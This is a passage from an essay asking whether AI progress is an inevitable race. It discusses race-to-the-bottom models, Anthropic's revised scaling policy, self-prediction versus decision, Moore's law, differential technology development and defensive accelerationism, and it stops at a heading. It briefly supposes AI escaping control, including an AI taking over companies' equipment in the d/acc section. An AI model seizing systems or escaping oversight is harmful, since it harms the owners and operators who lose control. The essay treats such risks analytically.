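Suppose a company worried about the leader enters the race and gets ahead of that leader by 0.2. If the newcomer minds losing as much as the others do, it has made the world more dangerous, because the old leader had twice the lead and could maintain a higher level of safety. The newcomer's good intentions reduce the danger only if it would rather lose than cut safety.

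Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, so can information about each team's capabilities. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut safety to exactly the level that keeps it ahead.

The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can respond to one another. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although customers will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files. So the model's percentages mean little, but its explanation of why a close race is dangerous is convincing.

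Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Time* in 2023 that AI need not be an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, the side that stops is at the mercy of the side that continues, but with AI, even the winner may be unable to control its own machines. She compares developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one of them reasons that, although sprinting may break the ice, he can sprint more carefully than someone else who might try it.

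If the chance of losing control of advanced AI is high enough, Grace is right that building it is not a race. Someone who thinks the chance is low, or that a rival who built it first would take all the benefits, will still see a race. So the disagreement is mostly about how likely loss of control is and how bad it would be for a rival to get advanced AI first. We can't infer either from the fact that several companies are building it.

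### Should careful developers lead?

Many founders in the AI industry have reasoned like the man who thinks he can sprint more carefully than Bob. They had doubts about the companies already in the field and started their own. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI, partly over its approach to safety, founded Anthropic. Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter calling for a pause.

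The best defence of such a company is that it would be more careful than the one that would otherwise win. Suppose a careless winner would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careful one a 5 per cent chance. If a careful company enters and has a one in three chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20 to 15 per cent. But if its entry makes every company hurry, and this adds more than five percentage points to each company's risk, the world would have been safer without it. The company must also stay careful under pressure. If its own risk rises to 17 per cent, its entry cuts the overall risk by only one point, even before we count the effect of any hurry.

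Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving rivals a motive to copy them, rather than building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is a better argument than the one about winning, because it could reduce the risk from every company's systems, but it gives less reason to be in front. Amodei accepts that a company can exert this influence from behind, though less powerfully, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

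His second reason for building AI is that authoritarian states must not build it first. In the race model this is a claim about enmity, and even if it is true, it would put pressure on safety. The reason also holds only while somebody is actually racing. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would get a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

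### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first seemed to answer the worry that a careful company would stop being careful. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company had said that its system of safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced the policy. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

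In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and more careful ones could no longer do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable system in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a system, and that promise lasts only as long as its lead. The second is when every competitor that has such a system, or soon will, can make a strong case that theirs is safe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It makes no such promise when a careless rival is close behind, the situation people worry about most. It has not ruled out pausing then, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026)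 says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

The new policy also formally allows the replaceability argument. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other companies' systems "unavoidably" pose, which the policy calls a "marginal risk analysis". If it does so while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate trust must approve it. These rules are sensible because they force the company to write down a comparison that people usually make in their heads. But the risks from other companies' systems are not simply unavoidable if they depend partly on how fast Anthropic goes.

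Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gives the fullest defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity rather than a warning. He therefore doesn't see the race as a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem. This is hard to reconcile with the policy, which describes a collective action problem. If rivals would rather all build than all pause, they won't agree to pause voluntarily, and only governments could slow them down.

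Karnofsky also says that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgment. Declaring a system past a dangerous threshold would have forced the company to stop work at great cost, so it was under enormous pressure to find that the system wasn't. He felt that pressure, though he doesn't think the company gave in. He adds that nobody can yet show whether some risks are high or low, so a company that stopped alone might seem to be raising a false alarm. These are good reasons not to promise a pause at a threshold that nobody can measure, but much weaker reasons to build. Karnofsky wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with a high-risk system if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

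Critics saw a broken commitment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't. The question is awkward for a company that hopes to lead by example, since rivals can copy it just as easily when it backs away from a commitment.

### Does the example outweigh the hurry?

Anthropic has some evidence that its policy has influenced others. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version in September 2023, and that some companies now use similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that such frameworks have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic also admits that it had hoped its thresholds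 would produce agreement about the risks and prompt governments to act, and that they mostly didn't.

The replaceability discount applies to this influence too. Karnofsky says that he and METR, a group that tests AI systems, developed the idea of these policies in 2023 and pitched it to companies. The British government was also asking developers for safety policies that autumn. OpenAI and Google might well have written theirs without Anthropic. If they would have done nine tenths of that work anyway, Anthropic can take credit for only the remaining tenth.

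The evidence that entrants speed up the race is also mixed. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it that year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and Google, which had been slow to release its own chatbots, declared an internal emergency and announced one within about ten weeks. The episode supports the claim that somebody else will do it, since Anthropic's restraint delayed the rush to release chatbots by only a few months. It supports the critics at least as well, because OpenAI, which set off the rush, was founded for the sake of safety, as Anthropic was.

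*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, objects that Anthropic's method induces rivals both to copy its safety practices and to race harder towards superintelligence. That is a bad trade if those practices are not good enough for superintelligence. Amodei replies that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. One example is its decision to delay training a new model by at least six weeks, which KTVU reports in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company's willingness to accept such losses is the right thing to look at, but a six-week delay is a small test of it.

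OpenAI's position has a similar tension. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. This is the uncertainty of the stag hunt, and companies could reduce it by letting outsiders check their precautions. OpenAI has also decided to publish its progress on a technical measure it treats as a rough IQ for models. This might help people enforce a limit, but in Armstrong's model, knowing how capable one's rivals are makes the race more dangerous.

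A careful company could reduce some of the competitive pressure by promising to give way to a rival. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Such a promise works only if rivals believe it and everyone can tell when it applies. If two companies each think they are the careful one, each will wait for the other to stop.

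## Is a trend something that happens to developers or something they choose?

White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, gives the example of a friend who comes into some money. You ask what he will do with it, and he says he'll probably gamble it away at the track. When you suggest home repairs, he agrees that they would be better, but says he was only predicting, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. He is treating his own conduct as something to speculate about. His evidence may be excellent, but you asked about a decision that is his to make.

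People who build AI sometimes predict when advances will come, though their own work affects the timing. In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be only a few thousand days away. An outsider could say that purely as a forecast, but Altman runs a company that is trying to build superintelligence, so the date depends partly on him.

### Predicting and deciding

You might conclude that you will lose a match because you notice that your opponent is better, or because you have some reason to throw it. Hieronymi (2026) uses this example in *Prediction and Decision* to distinguish the question of whether you will do something from that of whether to do it. Evidence answers the first, and considerations for and against the act answer the second. If the engineer choosing between agents and tools has built agents three times before, that is evidence that she will build them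 again, but not that her customers or their clerks would be better off if she did.

Jean-Paul Sartre, the French existentialist, called it "bad faith" when people hide their own freedom from themselves. Hieronymi finds two versions of it in his work. In one, a person pretends that a prediction has already settled what he will do, and in the other, he treats a decision as if it would hold without further effort. Sartre describes a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop, but who finds at the table that yesterday's resolution doesn't restrain him and that he has to make it again. A company makes the gambler's mistake if it publishes a safety policy and then assumes that the policy will restrain it.

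The philosopher Richard Moran developed Sartre's idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), which is about what his *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* calls the first-person and third-person perspectives on oneself. A spectator can judge the gambler's resolve only from his record. The gambler can consult the same record, but he can also reconsider why he wanted to stop, and his resolve depends on the answer. If he consults only the record, he treats his own mind as though it were somebody else's. According to Moran's *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, two critics asked what is wrong with that and whether it is a way of evading responsibility.

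Berislav Marušić, in *Evidence and Agency* (2015), holds that whenever an act is up to us, predicting whether we will do it instead of deciding is "epistemic evasion", which means that we "treat a practical question as a theoretical question" (quoted by White). White thinks this is too strict. Suppose you would like to phone your mother on Mother's Day, but your calls usually end with your saying something cruel. You could sensibly predict that it will happen again and send an email instead. You would be admitting that a resolution made now might not last through the call, while still accepting that the cruel remark would be your own doing. I think White is right.

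But White also describes a man, Pierre, who misuses an accurate prediction. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. When a friend confides in him, he reasons that he will let the secret out sooner or later, so he may as well tell it now and impress the popular crowd. White objects that Pierre uses his own weakness to get something a loyal friend would have had to give up.

AI companies can face both situations. Suppose a company expects its managers to cut safety tests short in the last week before a launch. If it gives an outside evaluator the power to postpone the launch, it resembles the person who sends the email. If it instead skips the tests now to start selling sooner, reasoning that it would skip them eventually, it resembles Pierre.

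### Forecasting your own next model

Imagine that a laboratory's staff plot the computing power they used for each of their last five models, extend the line, and forecast that the sixth will use ten times as much and be ready in March. They need a forecast like this to order electricity. But if a director asks whether they should train the sixth model at all, pointing to the graph doesn't answer the question, because the graph shows what the laboratory decided five times. The directors can't learn from it whether those decisions were good, or whether to make another like them.

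White discusses an argument by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that your chance of choosing something is no reason to choose it. This supports the earlier objection to following the "will of the universe". If the directors decide against the sixth model, the forecast will be wrong, but that is no objection to their decision.

Hieronymi argues that you can deliberate about what you are certain to do. You may be certain that you will marry your partner, because you know what you care about, and still have the decision to make. On her view, a defender of inevitability couldn't rule out deliberation by answering that the laboratory is certain to train the model. Deliberation is pointless when your efforts can't affect the outcome. In Hieronymi's example, nothing a patient decides will change the 30 per cent chance that her genetic condition will become a terminal illness. The patient should plan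 around the illness even though it is uncertain.

The sixth model is like the marriage. The directors may be 99 per cent sure that they will train it, but only because they are 99 per cent sure they will decide to. So AI progress could be very predictable without merely happening to the people who produce it.

### Other people's choices

A laboratory can properly treat its rivals' choices as facts, because it doesn't make them. If a rival has ordered 100,000 chips, the laboratory needs to estimate what the rival will do with them. An employee is often in the same position with her employer. If the engineer's company has already committed its budget to agents and won't listen to her, she can plan around that, and she still has to decide whether to stay, what to work on and whether to object. But the chief executive who set the budget can't cite it in the same way. (Rivals may also respond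 to what the laboratory does, as competing developers often do, and then their choices aren't entirely fixed either.)

Treating colleagues' choices as facts can also lead a group to do something all its members oppose, as when the chemists each take a weapons job because the others would. Five directors who all privately oppose the sixth model might each vote for it because they correctly expect the other four to. They could avoid this by telling one another what they think, since discussion can change votes, though it can't change the weather.

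### Oppenheimer's "organic necessity"

On 2 November 1945, shortly after resigning as director at Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer spoke to the scientists who had built the atomic bomb. The laboratory has published the speech as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He listed the reasons people had given for joining. At first they feared that the enemy would get the bomb, though this fear faded as it became clear that the war would be won in any case. Some were curious or wanted adventure. Others thought the world should know what was possible, or that the United States was the country most likely to handle the weapon well. Oppenheimer believed all of these reasons and thought he had given each of them himself at some time. But he said the real reason was that the work was "an organic necessity", because a scientist "cannot stop such a thing".

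Somebody could dispute the motives on Oppenheimer's list, and Joseph Rotblat left the project when one of them no longer applied. Oppenheimer explained the necessity by scientists' belief that it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind as much power over it as possible. Those are value judgments, which a scientist could weigh against the effects of a bomb, even though a necessity seems to leave nothing to dispute.

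They also fit the project rather badly. Earlier in the speech, Oppenheimer said that the work at Los Alamos had involved no revolutionary ideas, and that he didn't feel anyone there had learned very much from it "in a deep sense". If he was right, the value of knowledge was a weak reason to build the weapon.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History introduces its excerpts, *Oppenheimer's Farewell Speech*, by saying that Oppenheimer justified pursuing the bomb as inevitable. That is a natural reading, but he may have been describing how the work had felt, which would explain what the scientists did without justifying it. Although he described the bombs he had already helped to build as a necessity, he treated later ones as a choice. He said they would be universal "if people wish to make them universal", and he suggested an interim agreement among nations to make none.

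The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned in 1976 that the myth of inevitability was "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" (quoted in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*). It may have eased the consciences of the Los Alamos scientists who heard Oppenheimer speak in November 1945, three months after their bombs had destroyed two cities, though we can't tell from the speech.

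### How Moore's law became a target

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about an industry can affect the outcome, because it can change what companies do. The best-known example is Moore's law. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a magazine article about the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. That number had roughly doubled every year and stood at about 50. From only a handful of data points, he projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he changed the expected pace to a doubling about every two years.

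Companies began to plan around the projection, and in the 1990s they turned it into a timetable. The American industry's trade association drew up a national roadmap in 1992, and by the end of the decade chip makers in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had joined an international one. The roadmaps set out how small chip features should be in each future year and which problems engineers had to solve by then. Moore remarked that companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to the projection, so the trend more or less sustained itself.

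A shared date helps because no company can make a new generation of chips alone. Suppose ten suppliers must each spend $10 million on new equipment, and each earns $15 million if all ten are ready in the same year and nothing otherwise. Investing is worthwhile only if the chance that the other nine will all be ready is above two thirds. If a supplier thinks each of them is 90 per cent likely to be ready, the chance for all nine is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent, so it doesn't invest. If a published roadmap raises its confidence in each to 96 per cent, the chance is 69 per cent, so it invests. The other suppliers reason the same way, so their belief in the forecast makes it come true.

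It is harder to say how much of Moore's law this coordination explains. The roadmaps can't have started the trend, which had already lasted for three decades, but they may have sped it up. From 1995 to 2001 a new generation of chips arrived about every two years, rather than every three as before. Each generation roughly doubled the number of transistors in a given area, so there were three doublings in six years instead of two. Even if the roadmaps caused the whole speed-up, they added only one doubling, out of about 20 between Moore's 50 components in 1965 and the 42 million transistors of Intel's Pentium 4 in 2000. Competition between Intel and AMD probably contributed to the speed-up too.

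That calculation may understate what the roadmaps did, since progress might have slowed without them as chips became much harder to improve. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend stayed fairly steady because companies kept adding researchers. Even so, a target didn't guarantee success. Intel planned to make its 10-nanometre chips in about 2016 but didn't sell them in large numbers until 2019. I suspect coordination explains a good deal of the trend's regularity and some of its speed, but very little of why chips could shrink so far.

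### Who keeps AI scaling going?

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that language models' loss, a measure of their errors in predicting text, fell by about 11 per cent each time the computing power used to train them increased tenfold. People call such results scaling laws. They describe what will happen if somebody trains a larger model, not whether anybody will, so they are closer to what Popper called laws than to what he called trends. The trend is in how much companies spend on training. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, which happened only because companies kept buying chips.

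Forecasts help persuade people to pay for the chips. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) draws on sociologists who argue that promising a technology attracts the money, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Few people would finance that unless they expected much larger models to be worth having. Once a company has built the data centres, it has a strong reason to train the models, whatever its reason for building them. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes an earlier study of government AI policies in China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which portrayed AI as inevitable. The researchers argued that such visions create a "lock-in", because investors want returns and people expect governments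 to keep their promises.

Hiring can work the same way. A student who expects scaling to beat other approaches will learn to train large models. A laboratory that employs 200 such people will then find another large model easier to build than something different, and the next class of students will notice that the jobs are in large models.

Companies and universities can also produce the adoption that others cite as a trend. The Convivial Society, a newsletter about technology, calls this "manufactured inevitability". Purdue University made AI competency a graduation requirement, and software companies have added AI features that nobody asked for. A later count of users will show AI spreading quickly. The newsletter gives examples but no measurements, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came about this way.

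I know of no good estimate of how much of AI's growth the forecasts explain. AI companies have no public roadmap like the chip makers', and they keep many of their plans secret. Their models have also improved with more computing power. If models trained with ten times as much had been no better, investors would probably have stopped paying, however confident the forecasts were. Expectations help explain why investors paid before they could see results, but the results must explain part of why they kept paying.

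A forecast is not objectionable just because it helps bring about what it predicts. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (boyd, 2024) describes research by Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi on space missions at NASA. Scientists there projected their current work into the future as if that future were settled, which helped them work together while their funding was uncertain. A team could hardly spend a decade on a spacecraft without some such confidence, but it would still need a reason to want the spacecraft. boyd worries about forecasts that nobody checks, and she thinks AI companies face fewer checks than NASA, which has tight budgets and politicians to satisfy.

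### Studies of inevitability language

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) use published writings to divide participants in the debate about AI's future into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics". They trace the transformationalists to the historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s he extrapolated from how fast coal output had doubled and predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Skeptics have made bad forecasts too. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who thinks growth usually levels off, fitted a curve suggesting that internet use would stabilise at about 72 per cent. In the United States it is now around 92 per cent.

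Fisher and Severini conclude that if AI that matches people across many tasks becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. That is plausible, and the supplier example shows how it could happen. But "largely" is a guess, because they compared arguments and did not measure how these beliefs affected what competitors did.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied what people said to legislators. She analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted passages of one to six lines into themes, and one of her three main themes was that AI is inevitable. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman,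 said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." (Leach gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another.)

These passages show that the idea was common at the hearings, but the speakers meant different things by it. Dally was talking about algorithms that researchers had already published, which nobody can take back. Blumenthal was predicting what companies and politicians would do. Leach goes too far in inferring that Blumenthal and Altman were unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. At the first hearing Altman asked for an agency to license the most capable models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system. Blumenthal's prediction may still have mattered, since a chairman who expects a pause to fail is unlikely to put much effort into one.

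Barkett closely reads two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He finds that both authors distance themselves from prophecy and then prophesy, present advanced AI as the next stage of history, mention risks without changing their forecasts, and make companies like theirs seem indispensable. Altman's phrase "deep learning worked", for example, leaves out the people who chose to fund it and the other methods they might have funded.

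Some of Barkett's evidence is less clear than he suggests. When Altman says that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", Barkett takes the word "path" to imply that the destination was already there. But somebody has to pave a path, and Altman's mention of will suggests choice. Amodei's remark that humanity was already headed somewhere, "if not inevitably", is about democracy and the rule of law rather than AI. Barkett also argues that two competing companies would not have produced such similar essays unless their shared position in the industry encouraged it. He may be right, but two essays are too few to rule out imitation, as he partly accepts.

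A larger sample shows more variety. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, coded the sentences of 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, and scored each text by how far it expressed or resisted excessive trust in technology. After ChatGPT launched, the executives' already wide range of views grew wider, and excessive trust became more common overall. He found that the dominant story combined utopian promises with claims of inevitable progress. With only 14 texts, though, the change over time may partly reflect which executives happened to publish when.

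Inevitability is a theme outside the AI industry too. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare one text each by Andreessen, by a group that fears AI will destroy humanity and by a group concerned with present harms. They say that all three present AI's course as predetermined. But it is odd to call the two groups' views deterministic, since by Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account the first group wants governments to be able to halt AI and the second thinks people can refuse harmful systems.

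Studies like these can show what people said, which arguments they left out, and sometimes that a conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given, but they can't show that the forecasts are false. A drug company may advertise a new pill with every trick Barkett lists, and the pill may still work, which we would find out from a trial. The studies also don't show that the language caused anyone to invest or vote differently. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina both say they did not study the effect on audiences.

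### Whose choice is it?

Someone who believes that AI is inevitable could accept almost everything above and reply that calling the trend a choice exaggerates how much control anyone has. Drivers in a traffic jam all chose to drive without choosing the jam, and one driver who turns around won't clear it. Similarly, thousands of companies, investors and customers produce the growth of AI, and none of them decides how fast it grows. On this view, if we tell a junior engineer that she is choosing the trend, we blame her for something she can't change.

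That is right about the trend as a whole. People who say that developers choose it often write as if "we" were a single person with a single plan. The Convivial Society, which insists that AI is not inevitable, accepts that some people have far more say than others. Nobody chose the traffic jam, but each driver chose to drive, and the city chose whether to run a bus. Some people's choices also have much wider effects than others'. The head of a large laboratory can approve or cancel a model that uses a noticeable share of the world's AI chips, while the engineer can change one product. The engineer still has decisions to make, though they may matter less if the engineer has little influence.

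The engineer could therefore ask her colleague whose choices he has in mind when he says agents are where the technology is going. If he means their rivals' choices, he is telling her something useful about the market. If he also means their own company's, part of his forecast is a guess about what she will decide, and she can't base her decision on that guess.

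## Can developers change the direction or pace of AI?

If the engineer builds tools while her rivals build agents, the world may still get much the same technology at about the same time. A different result requires changing what many developers do. People can try to change the pace of AI or its direction, meaning which systems developers build and in what order. They have changed the direction of other industries, so there are past cases to learn from.

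### Getting the order right

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom agreed with inevitabilists that people probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because someone would violate any ban, and with some technologies a single violation could kill everyone. But he thought people could affect how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps which comes first. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies.

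If criminals could make a new virus from 2035 and doctors had a vaccine against it only from 2040, there would be five years without protection. With a 2 per cent chance of an attack in each of those years, the chance over the whole period would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. Bringing the vaccine forward by three years would cut this to 4 per cent, and so would delaying the virus by three years. The risk depends only on the length of the gap, so someone who believes that both the virus and the vaccine are inevitable can still reduce the risk by changing when they arrive.

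The same reasoning can favour building something dangerous quickly. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early, because it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, and because we would have to face its own dangers "at some point no matter what". But even if we do have to face them, they will be smaller if researchers have learned to control such systems by then. Sandberg reports in *Differential Technology Development* that people who work on AI safety still argue about whether the risks of waiting justify a "cautious but speedy" approach.

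Sandberg discusses the conjecture that, unless research stops, people will eventually obtain every important technological capability. Even if that is true, the order in which they obtain them may be largely accidental. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, for example. If Europeans had already known how to vaccinate when they reached the Americas, the epidemics that followed might have killed far fewer people.

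*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommends looking for safety, defensive and substitute technologies to advance. A safety technology changes the dangerous thing, as electronic locks on American nuclear weapons did from the 1960s. (Officers resented the locks and, according to Sandberg, may have set the codes to all zeros.) A defensive technology protects people without changing the danger. For example, cryptographers are developing new kinds of encryption before anybody has a quantum computer powerful enough to break the old kinds. A substitute technology provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

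All this requires someone to know in advance which technologies are dangerous, and experts can get that badly wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radar. Soviet military censors saw no use for his results and let him publish them, and American engineers used them to design stealth bombers. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature, such as the energy of a nuclear bomb, and harder for general-purpose technologies, which have many mixed effects. This is a serious limitation for AI, because a system that finds flaws in software can help thieves break in as well as help owners make repairs.

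Sandberg also explains that it may be easier to promote safe technologies than to stop dangerous ones, because one person with enough money may be able to start a project, but stopping one requires everyone to refrain. Suppose ten companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. By the same calculation, if ten funders each have only a 10 per cent chance of seeing the value of a safety project, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one pays for it.

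### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a movement around this idea. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains that the "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive. He agrees with effective accelerationists that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he wants people to choose technologies that make defence easier than attack, and to avoid those that concentrate power. He connects the two aims by arguing that when attack is easy, people live in constant danger until somebody offers to protect them and ends up ruling them.

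He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry devices that can detect the new virus after a software update. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive. That is enough for each case to cause fewer than one new case on average, and the pandemic ends two months later without any need for lockdowns or compulsory vaccination.

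According to 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First created a programme for defensive companies after Buterin's first essay on the subject. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that his plan relies on people building only the right things and on others admiring them for it, even though incentives often shape what a culture admires. The objection seems right about products like air filters, which most people don't think about between pandemics, because someone has to pay for such defences before the public wants them.

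The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be time to build all these defences. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, people also have to slow the dangerous technologies. His preferred method is legal liability. If users had to pay for the harm their AI systems did, they would want systems that respond to them constantly, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", rather than agents that run by themselves. He would also consider holding companies liable if an AI takes over their equipment, so that every hospital and power station has a reason to improve its security.

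If liability wasn't enough, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorization every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could switch off one company's chips and exempt another's. The main weakness is that governments usually exempt their armed forces from regulation, as Buterin himself points out, and he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

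### How a subsidy redirects research

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, worked out how a government could redirect research without giving scientists orders. In their model, an economy makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as solar power and coal power. The argument goes like this:

1. Each scientist chooses whether to improve clean or dirty machines, and goes where she expects more profit.
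2. She earns more where the market is larger, where the input's price is higher, and where earlier inventors have left better machines to build on.
3. The higher price favours the backward technology, whose product is scarce. But if buyers can easily use one input instead of the other, they switch to the cheaper one, and the advantages of the leading technology win.
4. So scientists work on the technology that is already ahead, and it gets further ahead.

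How easily buyers switch is the elasticity of substitution, ε. If one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the other, buyers use about ε per cent more of it relative to the other. Let α be the share of each input's revenue that goes to machines, and let A_c and A_d be the quality of clean and dirty machines. If scientists are equally likely to succeed in either field, then apart from a small correction for current research, the profit from clean research divided by the profit from dirty research is

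(A_c/A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

If α is a third and ε is 4, the exponent is 2. Clean machines that are half as good as dirty ones then earn their inventors a quarter as much, so every scientist works on coal. A subsidy that raises the profits of clean research somewhat more than fourfold would move them all to clean research. If clean machines then improve by 10 per cent in each period while dirty ones do not improve, they overtake dirty ones after eight periods. The government can then end the subsidy, because clean research pays better even without it.

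If the government waits ten periods while dirty machines improve by 10 per cent in each, the dirty machines end up more than five times as good as the clean ones. The subsidy then has to raise profits about 27-fold, and the clean machines take 18 periods to catch up. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues recommend acting early and decisively, even though the policy can be temporary.

A temporary policy works only if the inputs are close enough substitutes, which in this example means an ε of at least 1.5. Below that, cheaper clean power makes the economy richer, so people buy more coal power too. If the inputs are complements, like cars and petrol, the only way to avoid disaster in the model is to stop growth. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that the best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, because a tax used both to cut emissions and to redirect research would have to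 be needlessly high.

Evidence from the car industry shows that prices can change the direction of research, but that a company's past research makes changing direction harder. Using patents from 80 countries, Aghion found in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* that companies facing higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies also tended to keep inventing the kind of thing they had invented before.

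### What happened to solar power

Solar power is the best test of the idea. Adjusted for inflation, the price of a solar panel fell from more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s to about 40 cents in 2019. According to Sandberg, the price fell by about 20% each time the total number of panels shipped doubled. At that rate, the full drop takes about 25 doublings, and somebody had to buy the early panels while they were still poor value. Satellite makers bought some. Japan began subsidizing rooftop panels in 1994, and in 2000 Germany guaranteed owners of new panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the market price of electricity. Chinese manufacturers then built much larger factories.

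The 20 per cent figure doesn't prove that subsidies caused the fall. The figure would be the same if prices had fallen by about 11 per cent a year for some other reason, and production had doubled every two years because people bought more panels as they got cheaper. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik tried to separate the causes by studying how engineers had made panels cheaper, for example by using less silicon. In 2018 they estimated that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall between 1980 and 2012. That is good evidence that governments helped change the direction of the industry.

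Drago's main example of differential development is renewable energy. He says it now provides close to half of all electricity, which is too high. The research group Ember put renewables at about 32 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, including 14 per cent from hydropower, an old technology, and 7 per cent from solar. World coal use also reached a record that year. Governments made a clean substitute cheap, but they mostly did much less to make coal expensive, and the change took decades.

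### Tools, agents and the Turing Trap

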